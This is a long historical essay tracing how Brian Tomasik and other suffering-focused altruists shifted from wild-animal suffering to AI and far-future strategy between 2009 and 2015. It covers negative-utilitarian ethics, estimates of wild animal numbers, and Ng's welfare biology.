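# How suffering-focused altruists moved from wild-animal advocacy to AI strategy, 2009–2015

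## The people involved and the ideas they shared

Suffering-focused altruists try to do good chiefly by preventing suffering, which they prioritize over creating happiness. The distinctive cause of one small group of them had been wild-animal suffering, meaning the hunger, disease, parasites, predation and early death that animals endure in nature. Between 2009 and 2015, the group moved most of its strategic attention to artificial intelligence (AI). Its members asked who would build very powerful systems, with what values, and whether people with opposing goals could strike a bargain beforehand. Their most prolific writer was the American Brian Tomasik.

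### The circle around Tomasik

Tomasik, born in 1987, traces his altruism to a speech he heard in 2000 by Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate who ran for US president that year. Robert Wiblin's *Interview with Brian Tomasik* (2012) reports that Tomasik looked up the word "utilitarian" in spring 2005 and was delighted to find a name for his habit of judging actions by their effects on happiness and suffering. He had believed that animals could not consciously suffer, but he then read the philosopher Peter Singer on animals and changed his mind. Because there are so many animals, he soon came to see their suffering as the most important problem of the day.

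The other large influence was David Pearce, a British philosopher whose online book *The Hedonistic Imperative* proposes to abolish suffering by redesigning the biology that produces it. Tomasik wrote to him in June 2006. Pearce urged him to put his essays online and gave him a site for them, as Tomasik recalls on its successor, Essays on Reducing Suffering. Tomasik first wrote there as Alan Dawrst. According to his short autobiography, he worked as a software engineer on Microsoft's Bing search engine from 2009 to 2013 and gave part of his salary to animal charities.

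The others mostly found one another on the internet. Many met on Felicifia, which began as Seth Baum's blog in 2006 and reopened in 2008 as a public forum for utilitarians. It hosted some of the earliest discussions of wild-animal suffering, according to the post announcing the *Complete archive of the Felicifia forum*. Jacy Reese Anthis's *Some Early History of Effective Altruism* (2022) lists among the forum's participants Tomasik, the Spanish philosopher Oscar Horta, the researcher Carl Shulman, and two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill. Anthis himself discovered it as a high-school student. In *How I Started Writing about Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik also names Adriano Mannino and Lukas Gloor, from a Facebook group on the subject, who became close collaborators. He thanks Simon Knutsson, David Althaus and a group of friends in Basel, Switzerland, for help with his later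 essays on ethics.

The circle overlapped with early effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Anthis describes the movement as a merger, between 2008 and 2012, of at least four communities: Felicifia; the Singularity Institute, which was concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and its neighbouring forum LessWrong; the charity evaluator GiveWell; and the Oxford organisations Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. People who worried about AI and people who worried about wild animals were therefore reading each other's posts well before any of them changed cause.

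The people involved were young. In an interview with the writer Rhys Southan, Tomasik (2013) said that most effective altruists, including himself, were under thirty. He later saw it as a small warning sign that those who wanted to influence the far future were so young, because several of them seemed to him to greatly overrate their own importance.

Tomasik wrote far more than anyone else in the group, so most of the surviving reasoning is his. He also edits his essays constantly, and he warns readers of his site that he may no longer agree with things he wrote a few months earlier. An essay "first written" in 2007 may contain a paragraph from 2016.

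### Why they put suffering first

Suffering-focused ethics covers any moral view that gives reducing suffering priority over creating happiness. *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which Tomasik helped found under another name, uses the term for many views, most of which also value other things. Knutsson and Vinding, in a later introduction, include views based on rights, virtues or absolute prohibitions. Negative utilitarianism, a narrower view within this family, holds that the best action is the one that leaves the least suffering, and gives happiness no weight of its own. "Negative-leaning" versions give happiness some weight, but much less than suffering.

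Tomasik gave Southan several reasons for giving priority to reducing suffering. The practical one was that people could prevent a great deal of intense suffering, whereas the hedonic treadmill (people's tendency to return to their usual level of contentment after good fortune) limits how much happier anyone can become. He also felt that suffering is much worse than happiness is good. And he saw no urgency in creating new happy beings, saying "it's not right to leave others to suffer" in order to create more pleasure.

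The practical reason is the least controversial but also the hardest to extend beyond animals. In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (2015), Tomasik used Shulman's explanation of why pain outstrips pleasure in animals. The worst event can deprive an organism of all its future offspring, while the best gives it only a chance at starting one pregnancy, so evolution would have favored making the worst pains stronger than the best joys. A mind that evolution did not shape need not follow this pattern, and Tomasik accepted that an artificial mind could in principle have pleasures as intense as torture is painful. His case about the far future therefore depends on the moral reasons.

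Tomasik posed a thought experiment in which pressing a button creates one tortured mind and two blissful ones. The bliss is as intense as the torture, and nobody can help the victim afterwards. He thought it was obvious that one should not press the button, and argued that people who never exist do not miss the happiness they might have had. He guessed that at least half of people would agree, though he had no survey to support this.

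The usual objection to suffering-focused ethics is that good lives outweigh bad ones. Ord made this case in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), which he wrote for friends in effective altruism whose views had surprised him. He held that the average human life has a fair amount of positive wellbeing, so billions of ordinary lives add up to a great deal of value. He also pointed out that people trade suffering for happiness all the time, as when they go to the gym or sprint for a bus to reach the theatre. Suppose everyone wants to accept five units of suffering in return for ten units of happiness. Someone who counts suffering ten times as heavily must condemn the trade, although it makes everyone better off. Ord thought that overruling people in this way meant putting one's own tastes in place of theirs.

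Tomasik replied that a person has no single scale of pain and pleasure to defer to. Someone calm might accept an hour of torture for years of bliss, but during that hour the same person would give up all the bliss to make it stop. He sided with the person in agony. In one version of his view, happiness can outweigh a pain if the sufferer, in the moment, would agree to go on for the reward. This consent test allows for the gym and bus examples, but it gives less support to a view that discounts happiness at every level. Tomasik also knew that someone who gets nothing in return for a pinprick has no reason to consent even to that. Readers objected that a person in overwhelming pleasure might accept any amount of later pain to prolong it, and asked why he did not side with her. He answered that his intuitions ran the other way and that there was no right answer. His dispute with Ord comes down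 to a difference in moral feeling that neither man's arguments remove.

He was no surer about which version of the view he held. In a piece on his conflicting intuitions, Tomasik (2013) set out three claims that all attracted him:

- Enough happiness can outweigh a small pain.
- No pain is infinitely worse than any other, because one can get from agony down to a pinprick by a finite number of small steps.
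- Nothing could outweigh a day in hell.

These claims cannot all be true, because if hell is finitely many times worse than a mild pain, and happiness can outweigh mild pains, then enough happiness can outweigh hell. Giving up the claim about small pains leads to negative utilitarianism. Giving up the finite steps leads to a "threshold" view, on which some suffering is too severe for any amount of happiness to outweigh. Giving up the claim about hell leads to a negative-leaning view. Ord used the same chain of small steps to argue against the threshold view, which he thought required a bizarre jump in badness somewhere between two nearly identical pains.

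Tomasik could not choose between the theories, and argued that he did not need to. He thought the ratio of pleasure to pain in humanity's future would likely be between 1:1 and 10:1, and he would want more than a million units of happiness to offset one of suffering, so every theory had the same practical implications for him. This argument works only because his weighting is so extreme. For someone who counts suffering ten times as heavily as happiness, a future at the top of his range breaks even, so the choice of theory matters a good deal.

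Ord had called negative utilitarianism a non-starter among mainstream philosophers, but that seems too quick for the threshold version. In *The weight of suffering* (2022), Andreas Mogensen, also at Oxford, derived this version from premises that many people accept. The first is that a large enough population of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that enough of those slightly bad lives can cancel the benefit of adding any number of happy ones. Together with some standard rules for ranking populations, these premises imply that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives, and therefore that no number of happy lives can make up for it. Mogensen did not endorse the conclusion, and thought its biggest drawback was that it seems to make extinction desirable.

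That charge goes back to 1958, when the philosopher R. N. Smart argued that a consistent negative utilitarian would want to destroy the world. Southan put a mild form of it to Tomasik, who had praised parking lots for leaving less room for wild animals, by asking whether he would pave the whole planet. Tomasik said no, because many people care intensely about their own survival, humanity's and some wilderness. He added that some lives are worth living, probably including a significant fraction of human ones, and that extreme proposals backfire by turning everyone else against the cause. His answer concerns how to act among people who disagree, and it doesn't refute the point that an empty world would contain less suffering, which is why outsiders kept raising it.

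### How they chose what to work on

The group compared options by expected value, meaning the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Why Maximize Expected Value?* (Tomasik, 2007) illustrates this with kittens stuck in trees. One can either save a single kitten for certain or take a 50-50 chance of saving three kittens or none. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 kittens, against 1 for the safe choice, so one should gamble. If the gamble could save a thousand kittens, it would be the better choice at any probability above one in a thousand. Under this rule, enormous stakes can outweigh a very low chance of success, so people who follow it will find large speculative problems hard to ignore.

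Effective altruists compare causes by scale (how much harm the problem does), tractability (how much of it extra effort would solve) and neglectedness (how few resources it already gets). They multiply the three, so the good an extra dollar does equals the good of solving one percent of the problem, times the percentage of the problem solved by a one percent rise in spending, times the percentage by which one dollar raises spending. A huge problem can still be a poor choice if nobody knows how to make progress on it or if it already has plenty of money.

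Tomasik's answers to Wiblin illustrate this habit. On scale, he counted about 24 billion livestock alive at any moment and at least a trillion fish killed each year, with wild animals outnumbering domestic ones many times over. On tractability, he estimated that one dollar of online vegetarian advertising prevented roughly 120 days of suffering on factory farms and 20 fish deaths, and called that conservative. A few years later he was no longer certain that vegetarianism reduced animal suffering on balance. He also misjudged how neglected one problem was. In a later essay on the website Essays on Reducing Suffering, he recalled that in 2012 he had thought hardly anyone had considered the suffering of future digital creatures, but he found many papers on artificial suffering once he looked.

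### Four terms about the future

A *superintelligence* is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wide public with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He also coined the term *singleton*, which *Interview about Ethics and Effective Altruism* (Tomasik, 2016) quotes as meaning "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton could be a world government or one AI system, and its goals need not be humane. The stock example is a machine whose only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips.

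*Space colonization* is the spread of life or machines from Earth to other planets and star systems. It mattered to this group because it could multiply whatever suffering civilization contains. *Digital minds* are minds that run on computers. They could range from detailed simulations of people to much simpler programs, if such programs can feel anything.

### What "shift" can mean

The story of a move from wild animals to AI runs together changes of three different kinds.

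In 2005 Tomasik came to believe that animals suffer, which changed his view of whose welfare counts. In 2006 he changed his view of what about welfare counts. Until then he had been, by his own account on Essays on Reducing Suffering, a very ordinary utilitarian who thought it a moral priority to create new happiness. Pearce's writings, and a friend who held that no happiness outweighs extreme suffering, changed his mind. He retitled his site in 2008 to match his new view.

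People can also extend their time horizon while caring about the same kinds of beings, by starting to count those who will live in a million years. Tomasik says he made this change in late 2005, when he first encountered arguments about the astronomical size of the future and quickly accepted that the far future outweighed other considerations. He recalled this about ten years later, in the same essay on Essays on Reducing Suffering that describes his mistake about digital suffering. If the date is right, he considered the far future decisive before he had published anything about wild animals.

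Statements Tomasik made at the time show that his means changed while his values and time horizon did not. In November 2012 he told Wiblin to give to Vegan Outreach and The Humane League, two American charities that promote vegetarianism. His larger reason was that sympathy for farm animals might one day extend to wild ones, and he planned to move his donations to a group devoted to wild animals as soon as one existed. In an interview with Southan that began a year later and was last updated in April 2014, he said the best prospects for reducing suffering were stronger safety measures and compromise between rival factions, both to be secured before anyone builds AI with general human-level ability or settles space.

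## What was written and done between 2005 and 2015

Tomasik was interested in long-run outcomes before he was interested in animals. He traces that interest to Nader in the later essay where he recalls accepting the priority of the far future in late 2005. Nader called for "systemic approaches to systemic injustices" in 2000, and his run for president was unlikely to succeed but might have effects years later. In 2004 Tomasik wrote a journal entry recommending long-run over short-run altruism. Until 2005 he was an environmentalist because he thought protecting the environment would prevent more human suffering in the long run than helping people directly. He therefore already favored long-run altruism when he learned how many beings might live in the future. He describes his younger self as "a relatively simple-minded expected-value maximizer".

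Tomasik also kept notes at the time, which is useful because people tend to tidy up such memories. In 2003 his English teacher assigned a 500-word philosophical journal entry every week, and he continued after the school year ended. He sent a collection of entries to friends in summer 2005 and kept adding to it until June 2006. The collection is still on Essays on Reducing Suffering, where he offers it as a snapshot of what he believed at 19, including statements he now rejects. Pearce reserved the first web address for him on 12 June 2006, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, a chronology that Issa Rice compiled.

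The site was originally titled "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism". Tomasik changed the title in 2008, two years after his values changed. He did so at a friend's suggestion, partly because he thought "utilitarianism" was a dirty word in many circles, whereas almost everyone supports reducing suffering.

### An interview from 2008

In October 2008 Tomasik, writing as Alan Dawrst, answered questions for a blog called The Hoover Hog. Readers were commenting on the interview by 30 October. Because it appeared on someone else's site, he could not keep updating it as he does his own essays. The interview is the best evidence of what he thought before he wrote his best-known piece on wild animals.

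Wild animals were already among Tomasik's main concerns. He told the interviewer that research on how to help them could do a lot of good even if nobody could do much for them yet, and he put the chance that insects suffer at about one in five. He also worried about "laboratory universes", which involved stakes as large as any he considered later. Some physicists have speculated that an advanced civilization could create new universes, and he reasoned that infinitely many of them would almost surely contain infinite suffering.

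Tomasik was much less enthusiastic about AI. The interviewer asked why he thought enthusiasts for the Singularity (a predicted point at which machines more intelligent than people rapidly transform civilization) were too optimistic. Tomasik answered that many intelligent people doubted whether the technologies were feasible or would be widely accepted, and that some enthusiasts treated the idea as a source of hope, much as others treat religion. The interviewer then suggested that sadistic hobbyists might one day build simulated worlds full of suffering. Tomasik replied that it was not at all obvious that a computer simulation could be conscious, but he gave it some probability and accepted that, if it could, simulated hells might be a real possibility.

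He also mentioned that some careful futurists wanted to study the Singularity even though they thought it unlikely, because its consequences would be enormous. He reasoned this way about nearly everything else. He told the interviewer that he had been an atheist since he was about six and had become a Christian because of Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal punishment outweighs every finite cost. He had spent about a year trying to escape the argument before he accepted it. He called his beliefs "highly volatile", because he felt obliged to take whichever action had the higher expected value. Someone who would change his religion on these grounds could change his cause without changing his values, if he came to think advanced AI more likely than he did in 2008 or found something useful to do about it.

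### The wild-animal essay and its earlier wording

Tomasik first wrote *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* in July 2009 and last edited it on 24 May 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy.

The July date probably marks a rewrite. Tomasik links to an earlier, slightly different version subtitled "An Open Problem". Some form of that version was probably online by 2008, when the Hoover Hog's interviewer asked him why philosophers neglected wild-animal suffering if it was, as he suggested, an open problem. On 2 July 2009, the outside blog post *Life in the Wild, and Alan Dawrst* already recommended an essay of his on suffering in the wild.

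The gap between 2009 and 2020 causes more trouble. Today's English text contains a 2019 correction to one of its main theoretical sources, two opening quotations that Tomasik looked up in January 2014, and a remark that fighting climate change could improve the prospects for compromise among the powers that build artificial general intelligence. A reader who assumed all this dated from 2009 would conclude that Tomasik had been thinking about AI diplomacy from the start. Copies of the essay would preserve the older wording, but Tomasik has discouraged them. In a note on a repost of *The importance of wild animal suffering*, he asked readers to link to the essay instead, since more copies make it harder to update.

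The Center on Long-Term Risk's undated Spanish translation, *La importancia del sufrimiento de los animales salvajes*, gives a better idea of the early wording. It credits Alan Dawrst, cites nothing published after 2009, and contains neither of the quotations from 2014, so it probably dates from 2009 or the next few years. Both versions mention terraforming (making other planets habitable for life from Earth) and directed panspermia (sending out probes to seed other planets with life), but they differ in several places relevant to the move to AI.

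| Subject | Spanish translation | English text, last edited 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Top priority | Make sure that future human intelligence prevents wild-animal suffering and does not multiply it | The same |
| Dangers named in the summary | Terraforming, directed panspermia, creating infinitely many universes | Terraforming, directed panspermia, sentient simulations |
| Progress in AI | Might help to solve the problem, along with nanotechnology | Not necessarily desirable, because it may hasten other risks of suffering |
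| Whom to persuade | Activists, academics and the general public | Activists, academics and other sympathetic groups |
| Risk of putting people off | Worth taking, because the issue is so important | A reason to begin with the most receptive audiences |
| Compromise between powers building AI | Not mentioned | A reason to care about climate change |

The first row matters most. In the earliest surviving wording, Tomasik already treats present suffering in nature as small compared with the suffering future people might cause or prevent, and he makes influencing those people the main aim. The essay that made him known as an advocate for wild animals was therefore also about the far future. He asked activists to do ordinary advocacy by talking to other activists, writing to philosophers and publishing papers.

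His view of AI changed more. In the translation, AI is one of several sciences that might eventually help wild animals. In the current text, he would rather people wait to develop such powerful technologies until they have the institutions and wisdom to prevent misuse. He may have made this change in the autumn of 2013. In a blog notice that December, *Posts moved to "Essays on Reducing Suffering"* (2013), he wrote that he had rewritten significant portions of several essays in October and November, but he did not list them.

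Tomasik joined the forum Felicifia on 28 October 2008, in the same week as the interview, and eventually wrote more than 1,100 posts there, according to his profile in the thread *Values spreading often more important than extinction risk*. In March 2010 a member called spindoctor (2010) wrote in *Lobby group for wild animal suffering?* that "a couple pages" by Dawrst had been enough to convince him that wild-animal suffering was one of the key ethical questions. He guessed that fewer than a hundred people, perhaps fewer than fifty, were actively committed to spreading the idea. The next month Daniel Dorado, a member in Madrid, started the thread *Predation* (2010) about an early article on the subject. Tomasik replied with three papers that had first made him think seriously about it, including one by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng on the welfare of animals in nature.

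On his blog in 2010, Tomasik wrote about whether cockroaches are conscious, and in December he told relatives who wanted to give him presents to donate to Vegan Outreach in his name instead. In an April post about how easily people's priorities drift, he wrote that topics he once thought very important no longer mattered to him, while others he had never considered were now at the top of his list. He attributed much of this to small daily influences, such as the conversations he overheard and the blogs he read. He added that he had kept the overriding goal of reducing suffering for about ten years, and in his later work his priorities continued to change while that goal stayed the same.

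### Space colonization and compromise, 2011–2013

A question from Wiblin prompted the next important essay, Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011). In the current version, he argues that space colonization would probably increase total suffering, and that people who fear this should bargain with those who want to colonize space instead of fighting them. He first wrote it in December 2011 and lists major updates in December 2012, March 2013 and October 2013, and a last edit in July 2019, so the date at the top of the essay covers text from at least four stages of writing.

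Some parts of the text can be dated separately. Tomasik uses the computer game *Total War: Rome II*, released in September 2013, to explain how an AI might plan a war by simulating it. He credits one idea to Caspar Oesterheld, whose work for Tomasik's institute first appears in Timelines in 2017. His estimate of a 70 percent chance that colonizing space would cause more suffering than it reduces also appears in a Felicifia post he had written by March 2013.

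That post also helps to date the case for cooperation. In a passage he added to it and marked as written on 18 March 2013, Tomasik warned that suffering reducers could become a despised group, in the way that Nazi atrocities had made eugenics taboo and the Unabomber had tainted critics of technology. The 2011 essay now contains the same comparisons in nearly the same words, but Tomasik almost certainly added them in the March 2013 update or later. In his acknowledgements he thanks Shulman for encouraging the discussion of cooperation, and admits that he resisted the idea before accepting it. He doesn't say when he changed his mind, but the forum post shows that he had done so by March 2013. The essay therefore doesn't prove that he favoured compromise in 2011.

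The link between the two causes is clearest in another Felicifia post, with an introduction that Tomasik dated 6 December 2012. He argued that trying to raise the odds of an AI arising on Earth could do more harm than good. He thought the best option for some people might be to shape society's values, so that an AI developed decades or centuries later would care about animals and artificial minds. Shulman disagreed, and Tomasik attached his rebuttal to the end of the post. Weeks earlier, Tomasik had advised Wiblin to support vegetarian charities. Both proposals relied on widening people's moral concern, but by December he expected that concern to have its most important effects through whoever or whatever controlled advanced AI.

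In March 2013 Tomasik's position was changing almost daily. The day after he wrote the passage about alliances, he added a notice to the top of the same post saying he was now less convinced by his argument that efforts to prevent human extinction were fairly harmless, and more worried that they might be causing astronomical amounts of suffering by making space colonization more likely. On 21 March he posted *How to not support extinction-risk reduction* (Tomasik, 2013), which he had first written for a private strategy forum of negative and negative-leaning utilitarians. In it he suggested doing outreach among people who already worked on extinction risk, to avoid accidentally recruiting new ones.

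Later that year, Tomasik connected wild-animal suffering and AI on his blog. In July he asked whether suffering reducers should fear a future like George Orwell's *1984*. On the whole he thought not, because a ruling AI could design its subjects to want to obey and would have no need to torture them. His main worry was that AIs might simulate such societies to study them. In an October post that discussed insects and minnows, he described a conversation in a waiting room with a man who valued the beauty of nature above the suffering of the animals in it. Tomasik couldn't share this view and put the disagreement down to a difference in brain wiring. In the same post, he added that there were good strategic reasons to compromise with such people, and even with a paperclip-maximizing AI if one ever existed.

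### The Foundational Research Institute

On 11 July 2013 Tomasik started a poll on Facebook to choose a name for a new organisation that would study future suffering. Timelines puts the founding of the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), now the Center on Long-Term Risk, in the same month. FRI got its web address on 30 August, and Tomasik left Microsoft in October to concentrate on research. The Internet Archive first saved a copy of the institute's site in April 2014, so FRI seems to have been mostly a plan for its first months.

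Its subject from the start was future suffering, of which AI was one part. In 2014 Tomasik wrote a long essay on AI and future suffering. Rice's chronology omits the essay. He built the chronology largely from domain registrations, archived pages and public announcements, which are much better for dating organisations than ideas.

Tomasik later wrote that until late 2014 he had thought shaping the course of AI might be among the most important things altruists could do. He still thought so afterwards, but the work seemed much less urgent because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had set off a surge of interest. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced technology. Tomasik guessed that this was more than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) had received from all its donors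 in the previous decade. On this account, AI had already come to seem less urgent and neglected to him before the end of the period in which he is supposed to have moved to it.

FRI nevertheless grew. According to his online résumé, Tomasik raised its entire 2015 budget and hired its first full-time employee. That year he also worked as a software engineer for FlyHomes, a property company, and built a program to predict house prices in Seattle. In April, FRI published a PDF edition of his essay on space colonization, *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2015). Its abstract has "we recommend" where the online text now has "I encourage". In November, the Italian journal *Relations* published his wild-animal essay, *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (2015), and gave his affiliation as "Research Consultant, Foundational Research Institute".

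### What moved and what stayed

That byline is evidence that Tomasik had not given up wild animals for AI. It put the name of an institute for studying future suffering on his best-known essay on animals, six years after he wrote it. He also served on the board of Animal Charity Evaluators, which advises donors on animal charities, and helped it from 2012 to 2015. The Facebook group he created on wild-animal suffering reached 1,200 members in May 2015.

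The dated texts also don't show his time horizon lengthening after 2009. The 2008 interview and the Spanish translation both show him reasoning about suffering on a cosmic scale before he took much interest in AI. The only evidence that he reached this view in late 2005 is his own memory, but he held it by the first versions of the wild-animal essay at the latest. His basic values had also settled by then.

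The record supports two changes in Tomasik's thinking, one about the facts and one about what to do. In 2008 he doubted the Singularity, but by December 2012 he was planning around the values of a future AI. In 2009 he wanted advocates to spread concern for wild animals. By the end of 2012 he wanted that concern to reach whoever built AI, and by 2013 he also wanted compromise with people who would never share it. I put the most weight on these changes because each is documented in a dated forum post or interview.

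His donations also point this way, though the evidence is limited. Tomasik reports giving about $200,000 since 2009 but does not break the sum down by year or recipient, so the total does not show whether or when he changed causes. His advice to others is more informative. He recommended Vegan Outreach in 2010 and 2012. In the essay that mentions Musk's gift, he felt comfortable supporting only two animal charities, the Humane Slaughter Association, which tries to make slaughter less painful, and Animal Ethics, which promotes concern for wild animals. He had new doubts about vegetarianism and feared that general animal-rights groups encouraged wilderness conservation. He gave the long-term share of his money to FRI. This was a move away from vegetarian outreach at least as much as from wild animals.

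### Who else moved

Nearly all of this evidence concerns one man, and much of it comes from him. Less is known about the others, so his path may not represent the group's.

Lukas Gloor is the clearest example of the move from wild animals to AI. Tomasik, who knew Gloor and Mannino from the Facebook group on wild animals, reported on Felicifia that by early 2013 they were worried that drawing new people into effective altruism might do net harm, because some newcomers would work against human extinction and so make space colonization more likely. In September 2016 Gloor and David Althaus published the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, in which they warned that humans or misaligned AI might create suffering on a cosmic scale by colonizing space. This sequence fits a change of priorities, but it does not show what persuaded Gloor or how much he ever expected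 to achieve for wild animals.

The only evidence about Mannino is Tomasik's report of the worry Mannino raised in 2013. Althaus helped with Tomasik's essays, but that does not show that he ever put wild animals first, so he may not have moved from wild-animal advocacy at all. Kaj Sotala, whom Timelines lists as a member of FRI, received one of the Future of Life Institute's first grants for AI safety research in 2015. His grant shows that FRI attracted people who were already working on AI, not that wild-animal advocates changed their minds.

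Others on Felicifia had also been arguing about the far future. In an undated thread, *Are increases in existential risks good or bad?*, one member thought that fairly happy space colonizers were far more probable than severely tortured ones, but conceded that a negative utilitarian would have reason to fear the creation of new universes. Tomasik was therefore working out his views among people who knew the arguments and often disagreed with him.

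Outsiders still identified the institute's thinking with Brian Tomasik, its leading researcher. Häggström (2016), a Swedish mathematician who advised FRI, regarded Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford as the cutting edge of rational thought about the far future, and believed that FRI in some ways departed even further from the mainstream. As an illustration, he quoted a passage about Tomasik's work from his book *Here Be Dragons*.

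## Why many short-lived offspring made nature look like the largest source of suffering

Tomasik had a biological reason for looking to nature when he asked where most suffering occurs. In his 2008 interview with the Hoover Hog, he pointed out that the smallest and most numerous animals breed far more young than can survive, so most of them never mature. He and others built on this over the next seven years. The argument runs roughly as follows:

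1. Wild animals vastly outnumber farmed ones.
2. Most of them belong to species that have hundreds or thousands of young.
3. If a population is stable, about one of those young per parent lives to breed.
4. Most of the rest die soon after birth, often painfully.
5. So suffering in nature probably exceeds happiness.

Biologists use the term r-selection for producing many offspring, giving them little care, and losing most of them early. Humans and elephants are at the other extreme, having few young and caring for each one for a long time. Hardly anyone disputes the first three steps of the argument, but people disagree about how much the dying young can feel and whether anyone can add up their suffering.

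### How many animals there are

An early version of Tomasik's wild-animal essay, preserved in the Center on Long-Term Risk's Spanish translation, included a table of rough population figures. He has since revised the figures in *How many wild animals are there?* on Reducing Suffering, where he calls them amateur estimates.

| Group | Early essay | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 24 billion | 24 billion |
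| Birds | 10 billion (land birds) | 100 to 400 billion |
| Mammals | 100 billion (land mammals) | 100 billion to 1 trillion |
| Reptiles | 100 billion to 1 trillion | 100 billion to 100 trillion |
| Amphibians | 100 billion to 1 trillion | 100 billion to 100 trillion |
| Fish | left blank | 10 trillion to 1 quadrillion or more |
| Insects | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ (all land arthropods) |

The ranges are wide because little fieldwork has been done. For reptiles, Tomasik multiplied densities from a few tropical sites by the world's area of tropical forest and woodland, about 14.5 million square kilometres. One survey in an Indian reserve found about 10,000 reptiles per square kilometre, and another in Puerto Rico found 3.5 million.

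The ratio of wild to farmed animals therefore depends heavily on which animals are counted. With insects included, there are tens of millions of wild animals for every farm animal. For birds and mammals alone, whose capacity to suffer is least in doubt, the early table gives about five to one, and the later table gives between eight to one and sixty to one.

### Insects and very small probabilities

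In the 2008 interview, Tomasik assumed there were 10¹⁸ insects. He thought nobody should put the chance that they can suffer below about one in a thousand, because people tend to be overconfident. Even at one in a million, the expected number of insects that can suffer would be 10¹⁸ × 0.000001 = 10¹², or a trillion. Fewer than seven billion people were alive at the time, so Tomasik concluded that these insects would still, in expectation, outnumber humans a hundred times over. At his own probability of one in five, there would be about 30 million of them per person.

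This sum counts insects that could suffer, not insects in pain at a given moment. Insects are similar enough that, to a large extent, either most of them can suffer or none can. A one-in-a-million chance that insects can suffer therefore means that almost certainly none can, with a tiny chance that a billion billion can. Anyone who maximizes expected value treats this as equivalent to a trillion insects that certainly can suffer, but many people would refuse to. Tomasik replied that he was 99.98 percent sure he would not have a car accident on his next trip, and he still wore a seatbelt. But drivers can roughly estimate their risk from accident records, and nobody has comparable data on whether insects feel.

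He had some scientific support for taking the possibility of insect pain seriously. He quoted a review by the biologist Jane Smith, who reported that the entomologist Vincent Wigglesworth had advised researchers to assume, for practical purposes, that insects feel pain and to anesthetize them.

Another objection is that an insect's pain, if it exists, may be faint. Tomasik conceded in the early essay that his argument would be weaker if the intensity of an experience depended on how much neural tissue an animal devotes to pain. Vinding, in *Reasons to include insects in animal advocacy*, estimates 200 million neurons for a chicken and 15,000 for an average land arthropod. By his figures the world's 33 billion farmed chickens have about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ neurons between them, and 10¹⁹ land arthropods would have about 1.5 × 10²³. *What's alive right now?*, a later table of animal populations, has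 a hundred times fewer land arthropods, but even then they would have over 200 times as many neurons as the chickens. The argument from numbers therefore still holds after weighting by neurons, provided that insects feel anything and that neurons are a reasonable measure of feeling, neither of which is settled.

### One clutch of frog's eggs

A female bullfrog lays between 6,000 and 20,000 eggs in a brood. If one lays 10,000 in her lifetime and the population stays the same size, on average two of her young live to breed, one to replace her and one to replace her mate, and the other 9,998 die without breeding.

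Whether this family contains more suffering than happiness depends on how good or bad each life is. Suppose, for illustration, that each life that ends early contains one more unit of suffering than of happiness, and that each survivor has a very good life worth 100 units. The total is 200 − 9,998, or nearly 9,800 units of net suffering. For happiness to equal suffering, each survivor's life would have to be about 5,000 times as good as an early death is bad. A scallop may lay two million eggs at a time, so its required ratio is even higher. For a starling that raised a single clutch of six, the ratio would be only two.

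The essay describes how animals die to show that the early deaths are bad. A lioness may take five or six minutes to suffocate a zebra. Hyenas tear pieces off their prey while it is still alive, whereas a constricting snake can make its victim unconscious within a minute or two. A bird with salmonella may shiver, lose weight and stagger for one to three days before it dies. In spring 2006, the bats around Placerville, California, had too few mosquitoes to eat, and a local conservationist described bats whose ribs and backbones showed. Ice storms freeze birds' feet to branches. Some wasps lay their eggs in or on caterpillars, and the larvae eat the caterpillars alive over weeks, though Tomasik later noted that nobody knows whether caterpillars feel it.

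The early text adds that predation may often be preferable to the alternatives, but this remark is missing from the current English version. By 2015 Tomasik had also included experiments on fear, in which researchers exposed mice to a cat for five minutes and found them worse at learning a maze more than two weeks later.

He took an explanation of why dying in particular might be so bad from the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins. Constant agony would disable an animal, so natural selection limits how miserable its ordinary life can be. Once death is inevitable, how it feels no longer affects how many offspring the animal leaves, so selection doesn't limit how painful dying is.

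Most of these examples involve fairly large animals, but the arithmetic depends on tadpoles, minnows and insects. Tomasik admitted this. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's current text, he attributes the focus on large animals to people's habit of judging by whatever comes most easily to mind, and tells readers to picture ants, copepods (tiny crustaceans) and small fish. But nobody has a comparable description of what it is like for a two-day-old minnow to starve, so the evidence about pain is weakest for the animals the arithmetic depends on most.

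### Ng's proof and its correction

The academic support came from the welfare economist Ng (1995). In *Towards Welfare Biology*, he proposed a science of animals' net happiness (total enjoyment minus total suffering) and gave two arguments that net happiness is probably negative.

The first is close to Tomasik's. An animal that avoids starvation and finds a mate probably has a good life, but in most species, for each animal that does, dozens or thousands of others starve or are killed by predators. In one of his examples, an adult has ten young and three survive. If a survivor's life is worth 2 units and the life of one that dies young is worth −1, the family's total is 6 − 7 = −1. If the adult had five young and two survived, the total would be 4 − 3 = +1. So more births can mean more suffering, even when the species is thriving.

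Ng's second argument is a mathematical model. Pleasure and pain motivate animals through the gap between how success feels and how failure feels. The body uses resources such as energy or tissue to produce either feeling. Ng assumed that each extra unit of either feeling takes more resources than the one before, and that a given amount of enjoyment takes as much as the same amount of suffering. Natural selection would then tend to create the gap from some of each, because a moderate pleasure plus a moderate pain takes fewer resources than one enormous pleasure.

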